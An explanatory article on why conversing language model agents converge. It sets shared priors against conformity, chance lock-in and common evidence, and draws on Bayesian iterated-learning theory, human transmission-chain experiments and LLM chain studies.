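# Shared priors and convergence in conversations among language model agents

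## What convergence is and what could cause it

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to carry out a role or a task over many steps. Developers increasingly have several agents work together to discuss a research question, check one another's answers, or play the members of a simulated society. As the agents talk, their opinions, ideas and style tend to become more alike, a tendency called convergence. It matters because people treat agreement among advisers as evidence, but agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the advisers reached it independently.

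*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a 20-turn debate about medical marijuana between two copies of Google's Gemini Flash Lite. The instructions told one copy that it believed the case in favor and the other that it believed the case against, and the opening message was neutral. Within the first few turns, the copies were praising each other's points. By the end, they had stopped arguing and were exchanging statements about "our shared principles" of regulation, evidence and patient safety, although nobody had instructed them to agree. Agreement is common in such experiments but not universal. In debates between different models, xAI's Grok 4.1 held a strongly supportive stance throughout.

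The transcript shows that the two copies came to agree but not why, since several quite different processes could have produced the same text.

### Agents and their default answers

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers they prefer. Both stages make some answers more likely than others. A model's prior is the distribution of answers it gives with no assigned opinion and no conversation.

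Making a model into a debater adds little to it. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had a model write a short monologue in the voice of someone with a given opinion, then pasted the monologue into the instructions of a fresh copy. A script took the three sentences that one agent had written, put them after the words "Someone else replied to you with the following text", and sent them to the other agent. It returned the reply in the same way. The two agents differed only in their assigned paragraph and their place in the exchange. Everything else came from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, which are identical in copies of one model.

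Sometimes a model's default view overrides the assigned one before the conversation starts. Brockers and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for the thoughts of a person who strongly rejects vaccination. One attempt produced the monologue they wanted, and the resulting agent scored −1.98 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement that vaccines are necessary) to +2. Another attempt produced a disclaimer followed by a defense of vaccines, and the resulting agent scored +1.99 even though it was meant to oppose vaccination.

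The source of a particular default is harder to establish. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of agents lean against bitcoin and in favor of veganism, and suggests pretraining and post-training as possible sources. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) noticed that agents rejected false statements more firmly than they endorsed true ones. The researchers speculated that training had put more effort into refuting misinformation than into affirming facts. Copies of one model share all of these leanings, and models from different companies may share some of them because their makers use similar text and methods.

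### Transmission chains and cultural attractors

Psychologists had a method for studying this kind of drift long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described experiments using what is now called a transmission chain, in which one participant studied a story or picture and reproduced it from memory, the next studied and reproduced that version, and so on. The material included Native American folk tales and descriptions of sporting events. Details disappeared along the way, and what people reproduced depended on what they already knew. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct a story when they remember it rather than replicating it. If so, each reconstruction draws on the person's own expectations, and people with similar expectations make the same correction at each step of the chain.

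Later work on cultural evolution calls this destination a cultural attractor, meaning a version of an idea, story or practice toward which changes in transmission tend to lead. When people's copying mistakes mostly lean the same way, versions that began far apart move toward the attractor, and a version already there stays there even though nobody copies it faithfully. Random mistakes would instead make a story wander. In language, for example, generations of learners push languages toward forms that are easy to learn. A mathematical result about idealized learners shows when a chain of them must end up reflecting their prior.

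A conversation between two agents resembles a chain that passes back and forth between the same two members. But a participant in Bartlett's chains saw only the previous version, while a conversing agent usually sees the earlier exchange and has a role that may keep it from drifting. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether conversations have attractors.

### Four explanations

**A shared prior** could cause convergence by pulling every reply toward the model's default answer. Each reply is a little closer to the default than the one before it, so the agents can converge without persuading each other. Suppose two agents start at 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale and the model's own answer is 9. If they only averaged each other's opinions, they would finish between 6 and 8, but a pull toward 9 in each reply could carry both past 8. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026)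 reports this kind of movement in some model families, where the weight that agents gave to the correct answer moved outside the range of the group's starting opinions, which averaging cannot produce. The paper traces this to an anchor in each agent that differs from the opinion the agent first states.

**Conformity.** An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because others gave it, regardless of their reasons. The marijuana debaters may have had no common view of the drug and gone along with each other. To separate deference from persuasion, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses some prompts that show an agent only its peers' answers and others that also show their reasoning. An agent that changes its mind after seeing only the answers cannot be responding to an argument, though the answers may have prompted it to reconsider the question.

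**Chance lock-in** can occur when a question has no single best answer, such as what to call an object that has no name yet. Agents choose each word partly at random, so one happens to use a particular name, a second picks it up, and soon the whole group uses it. If the conversation is rerun, the group may settle on a different name. Lock-in requires some tendency to follow others, so it overlaps with conformity, but chance explains why the group settled on one option and not another.

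Agents may converge because they share evidence for the truth. Two people who add up the same bill tend to get the same total without any social pressure. Similarly, one agent may produce a sound argument or spot an error, and the other may agree because it recognizes this. Designers of multi-agent systems hope for this outcome.

High agreement by itself doesn't favor any of the four explanations. For example, each could explain the results of *The Social Laboratory* (2025), which ran 362 debates among agents built on a small Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to seek consensus. Final positions were very similar in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, and the arguments became less varied as the debates went on.

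### When the prior is accurate

Agents can converge on the truth by falling back on their prior. Chuang and colleagues gave ten agents, built on the older model GPT-3.5, different personas and opinions and had them exchange tweets about 15 topics with a known answer, including global warming and the September 11 attacks. The agents' opinions moved toward the facts. On a scale from −2 to +2, average agreement ended at −1.33 for false statements and +0.52 for true ones. But the model had already learned those facts in training, so the group reached accurate opinions without discovering anything new.

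*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) found the same drift toward the model's default on questions that no fact could settle. In its debates, Republican and Democratic agents discussed how serious a problem gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration each were. A model's prior seems to influence agents in the same way whether it is correct or only a preference. The useful distinction is what caused the agreement, that is, whether the agents would have reached the same position if the model's default had been different and the evidence the same.

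### Four tests

One test of convergence is whether agents that start with different opinions end up with the same one. Brockers and colleagues tried every combination of five assigned opinions for two agents, on twelve topics and with six models. Opinions usually moved toward one point for each topic, with most of the movement in the first round, although with Grok the distance between the agents hardly changed. Groups that start mostly or entirely on one side are a stricter test, because conformity alone would not move a unanimous group. When Chuang and colleagues had all ten agents start out believing that global warming is a hoax, the average fell to −1.3, well into disagreement. But the result depended on wording, because when the statement was that warming is real and every agent began by denying it, the average rose only from −2 to −1.2. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked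 Large Language Models*, groups that began mostly in favor of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it, and the pattern was reversed for veganism.

**Does the model's answer when asked alone predict where the agents converge?** Taubenfeld and colleagues used a "default" agent, told only that it was an American. Its ratings stayed stable, and over 40 debates per topic the partisans' average ratings drifted toward them. In one debate, a Republican named Andrew began by warning that climate policy would cripple the economy and ended open to a solution that balanced both sides, though he still thought illegal immigration was more pressing. The drift continued when the default agent was removed. Brockers and colleagues found a looser match on musical taste, where some agents ended up agreeing with a statement more than the model's solo answer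 would suggest. These agents also agreed with the negated statement, so they seem to have had a general tendency to agree rather than a view about Bach.

The closest thing to an intervention on the suspected cause is to change the prior and see whether the endpoint moves. Taubenfeld and colleagues had a Republican persona answer 100 broad political questions 20 times each, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers, and reran the debates with the original personas. Every agent, including the Democrats, rated climate change as a less serious problem than before, while the ratings for illegal immigration rose.

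A solo control tests whether agents drift without a partner. The same agents go through the same rounds but see only their own earlier text. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran one with groups of three copies that had started out divided. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 percent of the groups that debated were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent of the groups whose members reflected alone. A good part of the agreement thus arose without contact, but a larger part required it. In a simpler control by Chuang and colleagues, agents with personas reported their opinion ten times without talking to anyone, and their answers also tended toward the facts.

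The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it works alone and the experimenter assigns the starting opinions.

| Test | Shared prior | Conformity | Chance lock-in | Common evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do different starts end in the same place? | Yes | No, the end follows the starting majority | No, even identical starts can end differently | Yes, if the agents can find or recognize the evidence |
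| Does the solo answer predict the endpoint? | Yes | No | No | Only where the model already gets the answer right alone |
| Does changing the prior move the endpoint? | Yes | No | No | No, unless the change also affects how agents judge evidence |
| Does the drift happen without a partner? | Yes | No | No | Partly: an agent can catch its own mistake but cannot learn what only a partner knows |

The outer two columns are the hardest to tell apart. When the model already knows the answer to a question, an accurate prior and common evidence predict nearly the same results, and only changing the prior clearly distinguishes them. Even that test is imperfect, because further training may change which arguments an agent finds convincing as well as its starting answer. Questions of taste or value help because there is less evidence that could explain agreement.

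More than one of these explanations can hold at once. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes how individual bias and a tendency to conform together produce a biased consensus when there is little randomness in the agents' choices. Mixing different kinds of agents weakens this effect. The relative influence of bias and conformity also varies from model to model. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted several classical models of opinion change to groups of agents and found that adding a bias term improved predictions more than any other mechanism it considered. Agents built on Llama 3.1 followed their own bias almost exclusively, while those built on Alibaba's Qwen3 gave the most weight to their neighbors.

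## Why chains of learners drift toward their prior, and when they do not

Bartlett's chains suggested that people with similar expectations change a story in similar ways until it fits those expectations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a precise version of this for idealized learners. They were studying how languages change through iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before, but the proof covers anything that learners infer from one another's output. In the long run, the probability that a learner in the chain holds a given hypothesis equals the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner saw.

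Learners in such a chain do not argue with each other or defer to a majority, so a shared prior is enough to produce drift. The proof's assumptions are explicit, and later work has shown what happens when several of them fail.

### The theorem

Suppose a learner hears some sentences and has to work out the grammar behind them. The sentences are the data, d, and each possible grammar is a hypothesis, h. Before hearing anything, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, p(h). Each hypothesis also makes some data more likely than others, and p(d | h) is the probability that a speaker who holds h produces d. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the learner has seen the data:

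p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the overall probability of the data, the sum of p(d | h) p(h) over all the hypotheses. The learner then samples a hypothesis, which means picking one at random in proportion to the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.9 is picked nine times out of ten. The learner uses that hypothesis to produce new data with probabilities p(d | h), and the next learner sees only those data.

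To find where the chain settles, suppose that at some point a learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data that this learner produces then have probability p(d). The next learner turns data d into hypothesis h with probability p(h | d), so the total probability of ending up with h is a sum over all possible data:

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h) Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

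The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by p(d). The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So if one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, every later learner's does too, which means the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

The chain must also approach this distribution from other starting points. Each learner's hypothesis depends only on the previous learner's, so the sequence is a Markov chain. By a standard theorem, a finite Markov chain approaches its stationary distribution from any start if it can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. Griffiths and Kalish give an example that breaks the first condition. If two languages share no sentences and speakers never make mistakes, a chain that starts with one language can never switch to the other.

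Intuitively, the chain drifts toward the prior because the starting data enter the process once, while the prior affects every step. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw random samples from complicated distributions. They alternate between two quantities, drawing each given the current value of the other, as the chain does with hypotheses and data. Griffiths and Kalish conclude from results about Gibbs sampling that the distance to the prior shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each learner.

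Convergence to the prior means that if many chains run for a long time, the share holding each hypothesis at any moment matches its prior probability. Each chain keeps moving between hypotheses forever and never settles, even on the most favored one. The chains lose variety only if the prior is narrower than the views they started with. If the prior is broad, chains that all start from one view spread out.

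Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, and they caution against reading it as a conscious belief. It can reflect memory limits or experience in other areas as well as anything innate.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- All learners have the same hypotheses, the same prior and the same way of producing data.
- Each learner gets data from one other learner and from nowhere else.
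- Learners know how speakers behave, meaning that the probabilities p(d | h) they reason with are the true ones.
- Learners sample from the posterior.
- The chain can move between all the hypotheses.

The one-teacher assumption can hold outside a chain. In a very large population where each learner learns from one randomly chosen member, the proportion of people who hold each hypothesis also converges to its prior probability.

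### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 0.7 and hypothesis B has a prior of 0.3. Each learner sees a single observation, either "a" or "b". A learner who holds A produces "a" 80 percent of the time, and one who holds B produces "b" 80 percent of the time.

A learner who sees "a" gives A a posterior of (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.903. A learner who sees "b" gives A a posterior of (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.368. If the previous learner held B, the next one sees "a" with probability 0.2 and "b" with probability 0.8, and so adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or 0.475. If the previous learner held A, the same calculation gives 0.796. Applying these two numbers repeatedly gives the probability that each learner in the chain holds A:

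| Learner | Chain started on B | Chain started on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.796 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| Long run | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After one step, a chain that started on the disfavored hypothesis is almost as likely to hold the favored one as the one it started with, even though the observation pointed to the correct hypothesis 80 percent of the time. By the fourth learner, the starting point hardly matters. When 70 percent of chains hold A, equal numbers switch in each direction. About a fifth of the chains that hold A switch to B, which is 14.3 percent of all chains. Almost half of the 30 percent that hold B switch to A, which is also 14.3 percent of all chains.

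Better data slow the drift, but the chain still converges to the prior. If the observations pointed to the right hypothesis 95 percent of the time, a chain started on B would need 18 learners to come within 0.01 of the prior, instead of four. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, found the same effect in a simulation with 260 possible languages. When each learner saw ten examples, a single language could dominate for hundreds of generations, but over 10,000 generations the frequencies of the languages still matched the prior. An experimenter who stopped such a chain early could easily mistake slow drift for permanent lock-in.

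### Picking the most probable hypothesis

Learners might instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which is called maximizing. This gives a single learner the best chance of guessing correctly, but the endpoint of a chain of such learners no longer has to match their prior.

In the example, a maximizer who sees "a" chooses A. One who sees "b" gives B a posterior of 0.632 and chooses B. Each learner therefore adopts whichever hypothesis the observation points to, and the prior of 0.7 has no effect. Observations point to the wrong hypothesis equally often whichever one is true, so the chain spends half its time on each. With a prior of 0.85, a learner who sees "b" gives A a posterior of 0.586 and still chooses A. Every learner then picks A regardless of the data, so the chain stays at A permanently. The behavior changes at a prior of 0.8, where the prior and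 a single observation are equally strong.

The amount of data each learner sees also affects how often the chain holds A. If each maximizer sees two observations, a mixed pair favors neither hypothesis, so the learner chooses A, which the prior favors. A learner adopts B only after seeing "b" twice. A learner who holds A produces that pair 4 percent of the time, and one who holds B produces it 64 percent of the time. At each step, a chain therefore leaves A with probability 0.04 and leaves B with probability 0.36. In the long run, it holds A with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 0.9.

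| Prior for A | Long run, sampling | Long run, maximizing on one observation | Long run, maximizing on two observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the last column, a weak preference and a strong one produce the same large majority. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes this effect in a model built with Dowman and Griffiths in 2007. Learners in the model slightly preferred languages with regular word forms, but the chains produced far more regularity than the prior would suggest. Changing the strength of the preference didn't affect the result, while giving each learner fewer examples led to more regularity.

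But amplification isn't guaranteed, as the middle column shows. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found cases with and without it among learners who had the same three hypotheses and priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Maximizers who saw one observation held the three hypotheses equally often. With two observations, the frequencies were about 0.82, 0.16 and 0.03, more lopsided than the prior.

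Language models can behave in either way, because the program that runs a model can draw each next word at random or always take the most probable one. These settings aren't the same as sampling or maximizing over whole hypotheses, but the comparison suggests that a group's endpoint may depend on both the model's prior and how the program chooses words. An endpoint more one-sided than the prior isn't by itself a sign of conformity, because a chain of maximizers can exaggerate a small bias even when there is no majority to follow.

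### Tests with people

Psychologists tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a blue bar of a certain width and used a slider to set the height of a red bar. A yellow bar then showed the correct height. After 50 rounds, the student answered 50 more without feedback, half of them for widths that weren't in the training rounds. Those answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. The students didn't know their answers would train anyone else.

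The researchers ran 32 chains of nine students, eight chains for each of four starting rules. Under the first rule, wider blue bars went with taller red ones, and under the second, wider bars went with shorter ones. The third rule followed a U-shaped curve, and the fourth paired widths and heights at random. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to guess the first rule before they have any data and learn it fastest, so the researchers had independent evidence of the prior.

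Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had converged on the rule that wider means taller, including chains that started from random pairs. Three others settled on the opposite rule, and one had not settled by the ninth student. The exceptions are compatible with the theorem, because a prior that puts most of its weight on one rule and a little on its opposite should produce a few chains that settle on the opposite. The experiment supports the claim that chains drift toward the prior, but nine generations and 32 chains are too few to show that the final proportions match people's priors.

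Kirby and Tamariz ran an experiment in which each participant copied an abstract drawing made by the previous person. Some kept that drawing in front of them while they worked, and others had to draw from memory. The drawings made from memory became steadily simpler over the generations, which the researchers measured by how far software could compress the scanned images. The drawings copied from view also changed, but they stayed about as complex as the original. A bias too small to notice in one person's drawing could build up along the chain, but only when people had to rebuild the picture from memory.

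### Several teachers

People usually learn from more than one person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modeled a very large population of samplers choosing between two grammars, one of which had a prior probability of 0.6. Each learner heard three sentences, and speakers used the wrong form 5 percent of the time. When all three sentences came from the same speaker, 60 percent of the population ended up with the favored grammar, as the theorem predicts. When each sentence could come from a different speaker, one grammar took over almost completely.

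The grammar favored by the prior won if it started with more than about 45 percent of speakers. Below that, the other grammar won. With one teacher, the starting proportions would not have mattered in the long run.

The takeover happens because each learner must choose a single grammar to explain a mixed sample. Suppose two of three sentences fit the disfavored grammar and one fits the favored grammar. The learner must treat one sentence as a mistake under the disfavored grammar, or two under the favored one. Since mistakes are rare, the sample is 19 times more probable under the disfavored grammar. The learner adopts that grammar with probability 0.93, although only two-thirds of the sentences support it. The more common grammar therefore gains learners in each generation, which makes it even more common in the next generation's samples.

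These learners appear to conform because they treat what they hear as evidence and misjudge where it came from, not because they care about agreeing. More data strengthens the effect, the opposite of what happened with Kirby's maximizers. When the two grammars began equally common and the prior for the favored one was only 0.51, that grammar reached 51 percent of the population if learners heard one sentence each, and 98 percent if they heard three sentences from separate speakers. In a larger model with 27 grammars, some grammars with a high or middling prior ended up rarer than those with the lowest.

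Ferdinand and Zuidema trace the failure of the proof to the same mistake. The pooled output of several speakers follows a mixture of their hypotheses, and that mixture is not among the hypotheses the learners consider. The learners therefore reason with the wrong probabilities, which violates the third assumption above. Smith suggests that learners who allow for different speakers having different grammars might converge to the prior again. If so, convergence to the prior fails because learners take data from several speakers without distinguishing between them.

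### Learners with different priors

When learners have different priors, the theorem does not identify a single prior for the chain to converge to. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in *When extremists win* that the chain can settle away from the average prior and much closer to that of the learner whose views are hardest to change.

In one simulation, learners had to estimate how often sentences in an artificial language follow a certain rule. Half had a weak prior with a mean of 67 percent, and the other half had a strong prior with a mean of 9 percent. Each learner saw ten sentences and produced ten for the next. When all the learners in a chain were of one kind, the chain settled at the mean of their prior, as expected. The mixed chain settled at 27 percent, well below 38 percent, the average of the two means.

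The weak prior has the same effect as having already seen three sentences, two of which followed the rule. The strong prior has the same effect as having seen 11, one of which did. If x of the ten new sentences follow the rule, learners with the weak prior expect it to hold in a fraction (2 + x) / 13 of cases, and those with the strong prior in a fraction (1 + x) / 21. The chain is in balance when the average of these fractions equals x / 10, which happens when x is about 2.7. At that point the weakly biased learners follow the rule 36 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in a chain of their own. The strongly biased learners rise only from 9 to 17.5 percent. The endpoint is therefore an average that gives more weight to the learners with the stronger prior.

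A few such learners can shift the behavior of a whole population. In another simulation, 95 percent of the learners had no bias and 5 percent had a very strong preference for following the rule, yet the population followed it almost 80 percent of the time. When the same learners maximized instead of sampling, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth generation. Someone who saw only the result would wrongly conclude that most of the learners favored the rule.

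Extremists don't dominate in every model. In Ferdinand and Zuidema's simulations, each generation learned from the pooled output of the one before, and groups of samplers with different priors ended at the simple average of where each kind would have ended alone. Maximizers followed no such simple rule. So the influence of a minority with strong priors depends on how learners choose and on who learns from whom. The same issue arises in conversations between different language models, whose priors can differ in strength as well as content.

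### Information from the world

In all these models, learners get their information only from one another, so the theorem's result does not depend on which hypothesis is true. Even if B were correct in the two-hypothesis example, the chain would still end up holding A 70 percent of the time.

The world can influence the chain indirectly, through the objects and events that learners talk about. Griffiths and Kalish had assumed that what a learner sees carries no information about which language is in use. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption. For instance, if objects fall into two obvious groups, a learner may expect a language to have a word for each group. Perfors and Navarro showed that the chain then settles approximately at the posterior that learners would reach, on average, from looking at the world alone.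 In symbols, the long-run probability of hypothesis h is approximately Σ p(h | x) q(x), where x is a set of things a learner might see and q(x) is how often the world presents that set. The approximation requires that what each learner sees is reasonably typical of the world. The outcome therefore depends on both the world and the prior, which is part of p(h | x).

They tested this with 36 squares that varied in size and shade. The first participant in each chain learned random three-letter words for half of the squares and then had to name all of them, and those names went to the next participant. One condition had a gap between small and large squares, another had a gap between dark and light squares, and in a third both features varied evenly. After 20 participants, the languages in the first condition mostly divided the squares by size and those in the second mostly by shade. Both conditions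 averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match to the expected division. The languages in the third condition matched neither division. Each condition had only two chains, but the result is what one would expect if the endpoint can move while people's priors stay the same.

Learners can also get direct evidence about which hypothesis is true. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, asked when such evidence accumulates across generations. As Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) recount in *Cultural evolution with sparse testimony*, each learner received some data from the world and something from the previous learner. In one version, the previous learner passed on examples, which the new learner could not tell apart from real data. People at the end of these chains did no better than someone who had seen only their own share of data.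 In the other version, learners passed on the probability they gave to every hypothesis, and the chains eventually converged on the correct answer.

In the two-hypothesis example, suppose that B is true and every learner sees one observation from the world, which is right 80 percent of the time. A learner working alone picks B with probability 0.52. If each learner also receives one example from the previous learner and treats it as another observation from the world, learners in the chain pick B with probability 0.50 in the long run, slightly less often than if they had worked alone. The previous learner's example contains a little real evidence, but it also reflects the prior that favors A, and the new learner then applies that prior again.

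If learners pass on their full posterior instead, each one starts where the last one stopped, and the original prior counts only once. The tenth learner has the same belief as if it had seen all ten observations itself. If eight of the ten point to B, the probability of B is above 0.999. Passing on examples gives a different result because an example doesn't show how confident its author was or how much evidence the author had.

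Ordinary communication falls between these extremes. Whalen and colleagues studied one intermediate case with 927 participants, who had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets", an invented category. Each person watched a machine test two, four or six of the blocks. The machine lit up 90 percent of the time for a blicket and 10 percent of the time for any other block. Each person also saw the previous participant's verdict on all eight blocks, but not that person's reasons or confidence. When people saw two blocks tested, the first few generations to receive verdicts made fewer errors than the people who started the chains. In most conditions, however, the improvement was limited, as the researchers' model had predicted. Passing on verdicts helped, but people still didn't always find the hardest categories.

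### From chains to conversations

The theorem's first assumption is that all learners share the same prior. Copies of one language model meet this assumption better than people do, unless their instructions differ. A conversation does not meet most of the theorem's other assumptions.

The most obvious difference from a chain of learners is that conversing agents can usually reread the earlier exchange and their assigned roles, so the starting point keeps some of its influence. This could slow or stop the drift, much as drawings kept their complexity when people could see the original. But the agents' own replies also stay in view. Each reply already reflects the prior, so an agent that treats these replies as new evidence counts the prior repeatedly.

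Navarro and colleagues illustrate this double counting with a jury. Twelve jurors have heard the same trial, and each gives the plaintiff's case a probability of 0.6. They vote in turn on a notepad, and each can see the imprint of the previous juror's vote. They treat that vote as if it were right 90 percent of the time, although the previous juror had no extra evidence. A vote for the plaintiff raises the next juror's probability from 0.6 to 0.93, and a vote for the defendant lowers it to 0.14. In the long run, jurors vote for the plaintiff 67 percent of the time instead of 60, and the most common result is a unanimous verdict. Copies of a language model are in a similar position when they discuss something they all learned about in the same training. Their agreement can make each more confident without adding any information.

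Agents can also argue, which learners in a chain cannot do. When an agent explains its reasons and says how sure it is, it passes on something closer to a full belief than to a bare example, so a conversation could accumulate knowledge where a simple chain would not. But this only helps if the agents have different evidence, or if one has noticed something in the common evidence that the other missed. The shared prior may also bias which arguments the agents produce and which ones they accept.

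Finally, agents may be able to get new data by searching the web, running code or doing experiments, in which case the prior no longer has to determine the endpoint. How much the group gains depends on what the agents tell one another. If one agent reports only its conclusion, the others can't tell whether it rests on a new search result or on the default answer they all share. Passing on the search result itself lets them weigh the evidence and avoid counting it twice.

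## What happens to text and beliefs passed repeatedly between language models

According to the theorem, a chain of idealized learners ends up reflecting their prior. If language models behave enough like those learners, researchers can run a chain of them to infer a model's prior. They can also track how an ordinary text changes as one model after another rewrites it. In most of these experiments the output moves toward a limited range of results. This may be due to the prior, but it may also be due to the instruction each model receives, the information lost at each step, or the way a program chooses the model's words.

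### Using a chain to measure a prior

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran such chains with OpenAI's GPT-4. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they told it the current age of a random man and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a prediction for a man of that age. For example, a prediction of 80 might lead to a man of 34, and the next prediction would depend only on the 34. In the theorem's terms, each predicted lifespan is a hypothesis and each current age is the data. The program sampled GPT-4's words using the model's computed probabilities, the nearest equivalent to sampling from the posterior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity.

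The other everyday quantities were movie earnings, movie running times, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains in which GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and chains about causes, in which it estimated how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off.

Psychologists had already used chains to measure people's priors for all of these. The human results were available only as published graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared them with GPT-4's by eye. The most common values matched for all six everyday quantities, though the full distributions sometimes differed. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's predictions were more accurate than theirs.

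In a stricter test, the measured prior helped only a little in predicting answers that GPT-4 gave outside the chains. For proteins that switch a gene on, a Bayesian model using this prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the second model had a slightly smaller average error.

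If a chain reveals a prior, chains from different starting points should end up with the same distribution. The causal chains began from four combinations of weak and strong causes, and a statistical test indicated that they had settled by the seventh or eighth step. The coin chains began from three different biases. But all the chains for each everyday quantity began from one very high value, such as a lifespan of 150 years or a movie of 800 minutes. Their fall to plausible values shows that GPT-4 moved away from an absurdly high start, but not that chains starting too low would have reached the same distribution.

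Even when chains converge, the endpoint may reflect a rule of thumb rather than a belief. GPT-4's estimates of a coin's chance of heads gradually piled up near 0 and 100 percent, as people's do. A model that just repeated the proportion of heads it had last seen would produce the same pattern. With ten flips per step, if all ten happened to land heads, the model would report 100 percent and every later flip would be heads too. More than half of such chains would get stuck at 0 or 100 percent within 12 steps.

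The same problem affects the chains that Zhu and Griffiths used for forecasting. GPT-4 was given a year in which human-level AI arrived and predicted when superhuman AI would follow. A program then picked a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and that prediction. The median forecast was 2042. But a model that simply added ten years to the year it was given would settle at an average forecast of 2044, because the program on average halves the forecast's distance from 2024 and the model then adds ten years. On average, both habits match what a Bayesian learner with a particular prior would do, so the chain alone can't distinguish them from a considered view about coins or AI.

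### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used chains to study text instead of estimates. Each chain started with one of 20 human-written texts, which included scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. At each step, a model received the text from the previous step and one of three instructions: to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, or to continue it. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of text, instruction and model. The six models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.

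Several chains began with the same angry comment from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had accused him of lying. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the text was calmer, but the writer was still ending the friendship over the accusation. When the model was told to take inspiration from the text instead, the chain ended with an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships. When it was told to continue the text, the chain ended with a tribute to a dead friend, whose laughter would be "a beacon of hope in our darkest days."

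Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero under all three instructions. The spread of positivity scores stayed close to the original when models rephrased texts, but changed more under the other two instructions. On average, texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral.

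To estimate the attractor for each property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = a + b × initial score

The strength of the attractor is 1 − b, and its position is a / (1 − b), the score at which the line predicts no change. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. A text that starts at 0 ends at 0.3, one that starts at 1 ends at 0.7, and one that starts at 0.5 stays there. The attractor's position is therefore 0.5. Its strength is 0.6 because the chain has removed 60 percent of the original difference between the texts. Another 50 steps would bring the first two texts to 0.42 and 0.58. The researchers also estimated positions from the first ten steps and judged by eye that these estimates predicted the scores after 50 steps well.

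By this measure, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. But the measure shows only how much the final score depends on the initial one, not whether the final texts are alike. If chains ended at random scores, b would be about zero and the attractor would appear to have full strength. The line also gives only one position, whereas the two Llama models' positivity scores gathered around two separate values. The evidence for an attractor is therefore best for toxicity, where the final scores stopped depending on the initial ones and clustered tightly.

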